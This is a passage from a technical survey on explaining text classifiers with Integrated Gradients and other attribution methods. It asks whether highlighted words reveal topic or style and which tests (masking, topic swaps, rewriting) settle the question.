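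Totals have their own weakness, as Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, point out. A word like "the" can collect a high total from random errors alone, while an average can put a word that occurs only once at the top. They worked with Anchor, a method that looks for words that keep the prediction stable when other words change. Such a word is called an anchor. They assume that some anchors are mistakes, and score each word by

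$$q = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,s_{+} - \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)\,s_{-}$$

where $s_{+}$ is the word's share of all anchors, $s_{-}$ is its share of all other word occurrences, and $\alpha$ is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. In the following invented example, a collection has 10,000 anchors and a million other word occurrences, and $\alpha$ is 0.1:

| Word | Times an anchor | Other occurrences | Average | $q$ |
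|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 500 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| Common name | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.099 |
| Name seen once | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The comma ranks first by total, the name seen once by average, and the common name by $q$. In a spam classifier for toy reviews, removing the words chosen by Mor and colleagues' method lowered the predicted probability more than removing those chosen by a sum or an average. They did not test the method with IG. The method could also hide style again, because a comma that gives a little real evidence everywhere may look the same as one that collects random errors.

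Other researchers have tried different compromises. *TopEx* (2023) adds up the absolute values of a word's scores and applies a weight that can keep or remove the effect of frequency. With absolute values, the positive and negative scores of "however" would no longer cancel out, but neither would random errors. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) combines scores separately for each dialogue act (the purpose of an utterance, such as a request). Removing the top features in these separate rankings changed the detector's predictions more than removing the top features in a single ranking for the whole collection.

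### Stable keywords for web registers

A more elaborate procedure can make a ranking reproducible without revealing style. In *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022) extended their study of web registers, again retraining XLM-R 100 times. In each run, they applied IG to the one-third of pages held out from training.

They divided each token's score by the length of the vector of all token scores in the page. A word made of several tokens got the highest of their scores. As before, they kept the 20 top-scoring words of each correctly classified page, then averaged the scores over pages and runs. Finally, they discarded words selected in fewer than 70% of the runs, words found in fewer than five pages, and anything without letters.

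Without these last filters, the top ten words for informational pages included "lollies", "verdant", "forebears" and "gerald". The ten scored between 0.79 and 0.93, but nine of them came from a single run and the other from three. The first word that passed the filters, "abstract", had ranked 45th with a score of 0.56. To find 100 stable words for a register, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

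The paper concludes that IG's attributions are inconsistent from run to run, but part of this inconsistency arises because some words are rare. A word that occurs in only one page is in the held-out third in about 33 of the 100 runs, and a word that occurs in two pages is there in about 55. Neither can reach the 70% threshold, even if IG and the classifier behave identically every time. Rare words can also get high scores more easily, since a word that dominates its only page gets an average close to 1.

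The threshold affects the results. In the 2021 version of the study, "lollies" counted as a keyword for narrative pages because it appeared in 66% of runs and the threshold was 60%. A threshold of 70% would have excluded it.

The words that remain are still mostly content words. The narrative list again includes sports leagues and news agencies. The opinion list includes "psalm", "bible" and "feminist", as well as "monday" and "thursday", which may come from the dates on blog posts. Some words have more to do with the purpose or manner of the text, such as "how" and "to" in how-to pages and "yeah" in lyrics.

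Rönnqvist and colleagues compared these lists with keywords from a linear support vector machine trained on word frequencies. Proper nouns made up 13.8% of the IG keywords and 6.3% of the support vector machine's, while function words made up 12.3% and 15.7%. The support vector machine's list included "or", "it" and "we", which fit earlier linguistic descriptions of registers. Its keywords were also more stable, appearing in an average of 92% of runs compared with 74% for IG, although it excluded from the start the many rare words found in fewer than 0.05% of pages.

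Rönnqvist and colleagues regard more content words and fewer function words as a sign of good keywords, as is common in corpus linguistics, but this is a disadvantage for someone looking for style. Their procedure also makes keyword lists with few function words likely, because words with many small scores rarely reach the top 20 of a page. The final filter removes all punctuation. The lists therefore don't show how much XLM-R relied on function words or punctuation.

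### Highlighted passages in political advertising

A word's meaning in a ranking can also be unclear. *Learning from Machines* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2022) gives the example of "mother", a strongly Republican word in US congressional debates on abortion, though few people would guess this from the word alone. Jacobs-Harukawa therefore mainly used IG to annotate passages in Facebook advertisements from US presidential campaigns. The task for the RoBERTa-based classifiers was to distinguish Trump's advertisements from Biden's, Sanders's from Warren's, or those of eleven Democratic candidates from one another.

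The highlights depend on the comparison. In one Biden advertisement, the phrase "defeat Donald Trump" had a high score when the alternative was Trump. When the alternatives were other Democrats, "Donald Trump" still counted towards Biden but "defeat" counted against him. A colon had the highest score in the first sentence, and phrases such as "put your faith in" and "our nation" also stood out. Jacobs-Harukawa suggests that these phrases belong to a rhetoric of Christian morality. This reading is plausible, but IG provides only the scores, and Jacobs-Harukawa acknowledges that they do not explain why a phrase matters.

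Jacobs-Harukawa also ranked words by their average scores. The top words for Biden against Trump included "Joe", "Donald" and "Barack", and those for Sanders against Warren began with "Bernie" and "contribution". For Warren, they included "chip" and "grassroots". Sanders's "contribution" and Warren's "chip in" arguably differ in style, since both are used to ask for money, but in the ranking these words appear among names and political issues.

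To test the highlights, Jacobs-Harukawa trained new classifiers on the top-scoring tenth of the tokens in each advertisement. These were at least as accurate as classifiers trained on the full text, while classifiers trained on the remaining text did worse. The highlighted words therefore contain much of the information about the campaign, although this test doesn't show which words the original classifiers used. The result suggests that the evidence in these advertisements is concentrated in a few words, such as names and slogans. Highlights show this kind of evidence much better than they show a style spread evenly over the text.

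Annotating passages keeps words in context, which helps with ambiguous words and combinations of words, but it doesn't solve the problem of dilution. One of Jacobs-Harukawa's methods selects the continuous passage with the highest total score. With the invented scores from the first example, a passage of ten function words totals 0.2, still less than the name's 0.3.

### Scores for measured features

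Another approach is to explain predictions with features that describe a whole text, such as the rate of passive sentences. Borah and colleagues moved toward this by replacing words with part-of-speech tags before applying IG. Pylypenko and colleagues found correlations between hand-crafted features and classifiers' predictions, but these correlations do not show that the classifiers use those features.

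Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, built measured features into the decision itself. Their system judges whether two texts have the same author. It starts with Gram2vec, a program that measures more than 600 features of each text, including rates of function words, punctuation marks and pairs of parts of speech. The similarity $s$ between the two sets of features ranges from −1 to 1. A neural network then predicts a correction $\hat r$, called the residual, and the final score is

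$$s + \hat r$$

During training, the network learns to predict the difference between $s$ and the correct answer, which is 1 for the same author and −1 for different authors. The table shows how well each system separates the two kinds of pairs. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation:

| Texts | Gram2vec alone | RoBERTa-base alone | Gram2vec + RoBERTa-base | LUAR alone | Gram2vec + LUAR |
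|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Russian Pikabu comments | 0.65 | not tested | not tested | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The combined systems perform about as well as the neural networks alone, and much better than Gram2vec alone. The explanation of the Gram2vec part is faithful because the system computes $s$ from these features and adds it to the result. Anyone can check a feature by counting it in the text. But the residual is still unexplained, and because LUAR and RoBERTa can both learn topic, some of it may come from names and subject words. The measured features would not show this.

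Zeng and colleagues therefore calculate how much of each decision comes from the features. If the system decides that the author is the same, their "interpretability confidence" is

$$\frac{1+s}{1+s+|\hat r|}$$

For texts by different authors, $1-s$ replaces $1+s$. On Reddit, with LUAR, the average interpretability confidence was 0.65, but this figure overstates the role of the features. In one example, two pieces of fan fiction by the same author had a feature similarity of 0.20, below the threshold of 0.5 for a match, so the features alone gave the wrong answer. A residual of 0.82 raised the score to 1.02 and corrected the decision, yet the interpretability confidence was still 0.59.

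This happens because the formula measures the contribution of the features from −1, the lowest possible similarity, so even a similarity of 0 counts as a contribution of 1. If we measure from the threshold instead, the features in this example contribute −0.30 and the residual contributes 0.82. The share of credit depends on the starting point, just as IG scores depend on the baseline.

Measured features can also reflect topic. In one pair of stories by different authors, one of the largest differences was how often an adjective came before a proper noun, as in "vengeful Sith" and "wounded Padawan". This may be a habit of the author, but Star Wars stories also contain many titles like "Sith" and "Padawan".

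The system's short list of features is less exact than the similarity score. For different authors, it shows the features whose values differ most between the two texts, but the similarity depends on the products of the values. For this pair, the function word "further" came first, with values of −0.1 and 5.3 and a product of −0.53. Adjectives before proper nouns had a product of −1.14, so they lowered the sum of the products more, although the large value for "further" also pulled the similarity towards zero.

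### Written explanations from style encoders

Written explanations can describe patterns that no list of words or fixed set of features contains. Man and colleagues built a system that generates such explanations, with separate encoders for style and content. They had QwQ-32B, a large language model, write explanations for 132,000 pairs of texts with known labels, then trained the system to generate both the label and the explanation.

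This training seems to improve accuracy. On a difficult collection of texts from five sources, including board game reviews and questions about literature, the full system had a mean reciprocal rank of 47.3 out of 100. A version that predicted the labels without explanations scored 45.5, and LUAR scored 29.2. The full system placed the right author among the top eight candidates in 72.2% of cases, compared with 65.4% for the version without explanations.

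Better accuracy doesn't make the explanations faithful. The system learned to imitate explanations that another model wrote to justify known answers. It ranks candidate authors by comparing their style vectors directly, without using the written explanation. Man and colleagues present one example and no test of faithfulness. They acknowledge that the explanations need further work and that their quality depends on the language model. Zeng and colleagues object more generally to explanations of this kind because readers may disagree about whether a text is formal, for example, but can check how many commas it has.

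The one example, a pair of recipe reviews by the same author, also casts doubt on the separation of style from content. The explanation mentions the recurring phrase "make this again" and notes that both reviews end with "Made for" and the name of an event, which are reasonable signs of a shared habit. But it also mentions spices for chicken and beans in one review and lemon juice in the other. According to the paper, the system generates this explanation only from the two style vectors. If so, the vectors must still contain information about the ingredients.

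## What can be concluded from the highlights alone, and which tests settle the rest?

When Integrated Gradients (IG) highlights a topic word, it has assigned that word a large share of the change in output between the baseline and the text. The highlight alone doesn't show whether the classifier would decide differently without the word, or whether it would fail on another topic. Testing this requires changing the text or the topic and running the classifier again.

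### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked how much a user can learn about a model's behaviour from attribution scores alone. They considered three questions that people try to answer with such scores:

- Local behaviour: does the output change when a feature changes slightly?
- Spurious features: does the output depend on something the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray?
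- Recourse: should someone who wants a different output, such as a loan applicant, raise or lower a feature?

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as IG and SHAP. Here, a method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any given way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

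Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. Let sensitivity be the rule's chance of detecting the behaviour in the least favourable model that has it, and specificity its chance of correctly reporting no such behaviour in the least favourable model that lacks it. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

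The idea of the proof is visible with a single feature. Completeness then fixes the score at $F(x) - F(x')$, whatever the model does between the baseline and the input. The following invented models all have an output of 0.6 at the input $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0:

| Output between 0 and 1 | IG score | Effect of a slight change at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 0.6 by the midpoint, then stays flat | 0.6 | None |
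| Stays at 0 until 0.8, then rises steeply | 0.6 | Large |
| Stays at 0.6 throughout | 0 | None |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0 by 0.8, then rises steeply | 0 | Large |

Either score can occur with either behaviour, so we can't infer the behaviour from the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for every score and every behaviour near the input, one can construct a model that has both. When there are several features, they use models that respond to only one of them. By linearity and completeness, that feature's score is then the whole difference in output, so the argument for a single feature still applies.

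The plain gradient answers the local question for small enough changes, because it measures how the output responds to them. It can fail for larger changes, for example when the output has levelled off.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for IG that covers every possible model, but IG may still work in practice because training may rarely produce the models on which it fails. For example, with a [MASK] baseline, IG found the single tokens that researchers had planted in BERT's training data far more often than a random ranking would.

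Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. IG performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments, on both recourse and spurious features. But they computed IG with only 20 steps, tested no text, and treated each pixel of an image as a separate feature.

With text, people usually want to know whether removing a whole word would change the output. If removing a word means replacing it with the baseline token, the theorem's assumption about the baseline no longer holds, but IG can still give the wrong answer. In the earlier example, $F(t,s) = \min(1,\ 2t+s)$, deleting the higher-scoring cue changed nothing.

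Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose that a model's output can't change faster than a known limit $L$, and that one tries $n$ random changes of up to $\delta$ in one feature. The chance of finding an effect of size $\varepsilon$, if there is one, is then at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and there are no false alarms. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a chance of 92%. For ten features together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90%. Nobody can try every change to a paragraph of 80 tokens, so a researcher has to choose changes that separate the explanations of interest.

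### Suppressor variables

A classifier can also have a good reason to use a word that is unrelated to the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed inputs that improve a prediction without being related to what the model predicts. In their simplest example, the label $z$ is 1 or −1, and the model sees

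$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

where $\eta$ is random noise. The second input contains only noise, so it can't predict the label by itself. But a model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ removes the noise from the first input and recovers $z$ exactly. The second input is a suppressor variable.

With a baseline of zero, IG gives $x_1$ a score of $z + \eta$ and $x_2$ a score of $-\eta$. If $z$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 2, the scores are 3 and −2, so the suppressor looks two thirds as important as the input that contains the signal. (The paper's own formula for IG contains squared inputs, which can't be right for a linear model, whose gradient is constant. The suppressor's score is different from zero either way.)

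A style classifier may use topic words just to measure style more accurately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one author uses 12 passives per 1,000 words and another uses 8, and that both use five more when they write about chemistry. If they write about chemistry equally often, the word "molecule" by itself gives no information about the author. But a rate of 13 passives suggests the second author in an article about chemistry and the first author in any other article. A classifier that subtracts five whenever it finds chemical vocabulary can separate the authors in both kinds of article. Integrated Gradients then gives "molecule" a substantial score against the first author.

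Masking "molecule" would make this classifier less accurate, just as masking a shortcut would. Wilming and colleagues show that removing a feature, shuffling its values or searching for the smallest change that reverses the decision can't avoid this problem, since each makes the suppressor look important. The methods that gave the suppressor no importance use statistics of the training data, such as the covariance between each input and the model's output. For text, one can count how often the word occurs with each label.

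Whether the suppressor's score is a mistake depends on what the reader wants to learn. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the label, which makes sense for learning about the data. But if the reader wants to know what the classifier uses, the suppressor should have a score. Wilming and colleagues analyze a linear model with two inputs, so their analysis doesn't show how often BERT uses topic words as suppressors.

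### Gender-controlled sentences in GECOBench

GECOBench, the set of sentences that differ only in gendered words, applies the same definition of importance to BERT, so the altered words should get all the credit. Wilming and colleagues scaled each method's scores to add up to 1 and measured the share that fell on the altered words. One version of the data alters every gendered word in a sentence. A harder version alters only the words that refer to the grammatical subject, so "She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his aunt".

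IG did best of the eight methods on every version of BERT trained in the study. But on the harder data, most methods put less than a quarter of the score on the altered words, even though fully fine-tuned BERT classified 98.8% of those sentences correctly. A simple covariance between words and labels, computed without using BERT, beat every method.

This comparison favours the covariance, because the benchmark rewards exactly what the covariance measures. If BERT uses other words too, a faithful method must highlight them and will lose points. Wilming and colleagues suggest that BERT might use such words because of associations from pretraining or because they are suppressor variables. In one example sentence, gradient × input gave a high score to "she" for a BERT model with retrained embeddings, but to the name "Bella" for a fully fine-tuned model. On the harder data, a name could help BERT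 work out which pronoun belongs to the subject, which would make the name a suppressor. The benchmark can't distinguish the use of a suppressor from an attribution error.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A researcher who looks for place names can at least check whether they are highlighted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

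To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as dependent on the cue if more than 85% of its decisions switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

IG and the three other attribution methods could reveal a visible cue, such as the tag, if the user already suspected it and examined images that contained it. They were less effective for the blurred background. On images without the cue, explanations of models that relied on it looked too much like those of normal models to give a clear warning. The methods also marked the cue in models that did not rely on it.

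In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations helped people detect a cue they had not been told about. That study used SmoothGrad, a different attribution method from IG. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about some types of explanation and proposes a way to compare how well they reveal unknown shortcuts.

These results come from images, but a tag differs from a blur much as a place name differs from a style. A highlight can mark a name because it has a definite position, which an unexpected cue such as paragraph length lacks. Adebayo and colleagues' check also works for text. Someone could insert "Bilbao" into German originals and count how many the classifier then labels as translations.

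### Masking, retraining and unseen topics

Masking topic words in the test texts shows whether the existing classifier relies on them. As with the translations, unfamiliar placeholders can exaggerate the loss of accuracy, and names left unmasked can hide it. Masking an equal number of other words in a second copy of the texts shows roughly how much accuracy is lost through damage to the text alone. Comparing the classifier's probabilities as well as its decisions reveals smaller effects.

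Retraining on masked texts shows how well a classifier can do without the masked words, but not what the original classifier used. Testing on unseen topics shows whether what a classifier learned carries over to them, although a drop in accuracy may have causes other than reliance on topic. Two methods can reach the same accuracy on unseen topics but make very different errors.

### The topic confusion task

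Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, designed a test that separates errors related to topic from other errors. They used 508 Guardian articles by 13 authors, each of whom had written about politics, society, the UK and the world. For each trial, they split 12 of the authors into two groups of six. In training, the first group's articles were all on one topic and the second group's were all on another. In testing, the groups swapped topics. They used the remaining two topics to tune the settings.

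The swap would not affect a classifier that had learned only style. One that chose the group by topic would get every text wrong, because it would always pick an author from the other group. Mistaking an author for someone in the same group suggests instead that the classifier has not captured the author's style well enough, since both authors wrote about the same topic in training.

The table shows average results over 100 ways of choosing the topics and groups, in per cent. The fifth column is calculated from the two before it:

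| Method | Right author | Wrong author, same group | Wrong author, other group | Other group's share of errors | Accuracy on unseen topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0 | 11.5 | 16.6 | 59 | 71.0 |
| Word sequences | 62.5 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 79 | 77.7 |
| Word sequences, rare words masked | 76.8 | 7.9 | 15.3 | 66 | 77.9 |
| The same with part-of-speech and other style features | 83.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 60 | 82.8 |
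| BERT, frozen | 33.1 | 19.9 | 47.0 | 70 | 37.5 |
| BERT, one language model per author | 52.1 | 8.4 | 39.6 | 83 | 71.1 |
| Guessing | 8.3 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 55 | 7.7 |

Part-of-speech sequences and the BERT method with one model per author were both 71% accurate on unseen topics. When the topics were swapped, the BERT method wrongly chose an author from the other group more than twice as often as part-of-speech sequences did. Masking rare words halved these errors for word sequences but left errors within the group unchanged, as expected if the masked words mainly indicated the topic.

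Altakrori and colleagues attribute all errors in the other group to topic, but random guessing would also produce some of them. Six of the 11 wrong authors belong to that group, so 55% of errors would fall there by chance. Part-of-speech sequences are close to that, at 59%. The frozen BERT model's 47% is high partly because the model is wrong about two thirds of all texts, not only because of topic.

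The frozen BERT method trained only the final classification layer on the articles. The other BERT method trained a separate language model for each author, starting from BERT's embeddings, and chose the author whose model gave the text the highest probability. Neither method was an ordinary fine-tuned classifier, so the table doesn't show how a fully fine-tuned BERT would do.

The task also needs authors who have all written about the same topics, which few collections provide. Topic separates the two groups perfectly in training, which strongly favors learning topic. The task compares how different methods behave in that situation, but doesn't show what a classifier trained on other data has learned. To apply the idea to an existing classifier, one can test the classifier only on texts in which the authors write about each other's usual subjects.

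### Topic-only baselines

One can also ask how far topic alone would get. In the experiment with Opus 5.5 in *Frontier models need only one text*, a preprint dated December 1, 2026, all 34 papers appeared after the model's training data ended, and an AI-text detector had classified them as written by people. The model had to name one junior and one senior researcher, and an answer counted as correct if either was an author of the paper:

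| Input | Question | Papers with an author named |
|---|---|---|
| Five topic keywords | Who works on this problem? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this problem? | 53% |
| Full text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

Five keywords are too few to represent a paper's topic, while an abstract also reflects style, so the contribution of topic probably lies between the first two rows. The rise from 53% to 76% doesn't measure style either, because the full text adds citations and the question changes. In the first two rows, the prompt told the model that it was not being asked who wrote the paper. With only 34 papers, the 53% could easily be off by 17 points in either direction.

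Citations can be a strong clue to authorship, separate from style. The researchers removed author names and bibliographies but kept in-text citations. In a larger sample of 120 papers, another Anthropic model, Fable 5.2, named an author for 72% of papers that cited their authors' own work and 42% of the others.

Topic helped much less with peer reviews. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer in 2.0% of cases from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, compared with 28.4% from the full review. Many people could review a paper on a given subject, and the review helps narrow them down by also showing the reviewer's opinions and expertise.

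For a BERT classifier, the equivalent is to train a second classifier on topic information only, such as keywords or a topic model's output. A high score shows that topic could predict the labels, but not that the original classifier uses it. A low score may just mean that the keywords left out the informative part of the topic.

### Rewriting style or topic alone

Rewriting can change one property of a text while keeping the other. The same preprint had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style but preserve the content, then asked Opus 5.5 again who wrote them. Opus's accuracy fell from 35% to 31% for papers, from 20% to 16% for stories, from 17% to 10% for Reddit comments and from 41% to 16% for private peer reviews. Content therefore seems enough to identify most of the papers' authors the model could name at all, while wording matters much more in the reviews. But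 the reviews came from only six people, and the rewriting may have removed some content or left traces of style.

The opposite rewrite changes the topic and keeps the style. In the translation data, one could replace Spanish place names with German ones and leave the rest of each paragraph alone. The result is still natural text, unlike text full of placeholders. If a language model does the rewriting, it may also alter the style, so one should check that the rates of function words and punctuation are unchanged. A topic-only classifier can confirm that the topic has changed.

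Swapping topics and rewriting texts have an advantage over masking because they put topic and style in conflict. In an ordinary text, both usually point to the same author, so the classifier can still identify the author from one when the other is masked. When an author writes about someone else's usual subject, the classifier's decision shows which kind of evidence it relies on more.

### A worked diagnosis

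Suppose that a fine-tuned BERT classifier distinguishes two newspaper columnists. One writes mainly about football and the other mainly about politics, but a tenth of each columnist's articles are on the other's subject. IG highlights names of clubs and politicians. The tests give these invented results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test articles | 93% correct |
| Separate classifier given only keywords | 88% correct |
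| Topic words masked at test time | 80% correct |
| Same number of other words masked | 92% correct |
| Classifier retrained and tested on masked articles | 86% correct |
| Original classifier, only articles on the other columnist's subject | 42% correct |
| Retrained classifier, masked versions of the same articles | 81% correct |
| Topic rewritten, style kept | 56% of decisions change |
| Style rewritten, topic kept | 12% of decisions change |

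The keyword classifier's results show that topic is a good predictor of the author. The original classifier depends on topic, because masking topic words lowers its score by 13 points, while masking other words lowers it by only one. The clearest result is that when topic and style disagree, its predictions match the topic more often than the style, and it scores 42%, which is worse than guessing. The two kinds of rewriting confirm this.

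The retrained classifier does almost as well on the swapped subjects as on ordinary articles, so the columnists' styles differ enough to tell the writers apart. The original classifier made little use of that difference.

These results confirm that the classifier uses topic, but IG could still overstate how much topic matters. Suppose the logit is 4.0 higher for an average article than for a text of [MASK] tokens, and the IG scores of all topic words add up to 2.6 of that difference. If masking all the topic words together lowers the logit by 2.4, the two measurements roughly agree. They don't have to match exactly, because IG also splits the effect of word combinations among the individual words.

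The same highlights could have appeared alongside very different test results. Suppose the original classifier had scored 91% on the swapped subjects, and masking topic words had lowered its score by only one point. Topic would then have little influence on its decisions, and the IG totals would help decide between the other two explanations. If the topic words' IG scores still totaled 2.6 but masking those words lowered the logit by only 0.2, IG would be overstating their effect. If the scores totaled 0.3 and hundreds of other tokens shared the remaining 3.7, they could be correct, and the names would stand out only because the evidence of style is spread across so many tokens.

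The table shows what each explanation predicts when it holds alone:

| Test | The classifier uses topic | IG overstates the word | The style has no word-sized form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-only baseline | Well above guessing | Any result | Any result |
| Masking topic words, compared with other words | Much larger loss | Similar loss | Similar loss |
| Authors write about each other's subjects | Errors follow the topic | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
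| Topic rewritten, style kept | Many decisions change | Few decisions change | Few decisions change |
| Style rewritten, topic kept | Few decisions change | Many decisions change | Many decisions change |
| IG scores of topic words added up | Large total, and masking them has a large effect | Large total, but masking them has little effect | Small total, and masking them has little effect |

If a classifier uses both topic and style, its results will fall between the columns. If topic is a suppressor, topic alone will predict the author no better than guessing, yet masking topic words will lower accuracy. The classifier then probably uses topic to interpret style, as with passives in chemistry articles, and removing topic words from its training data could make it worse at recognising style.
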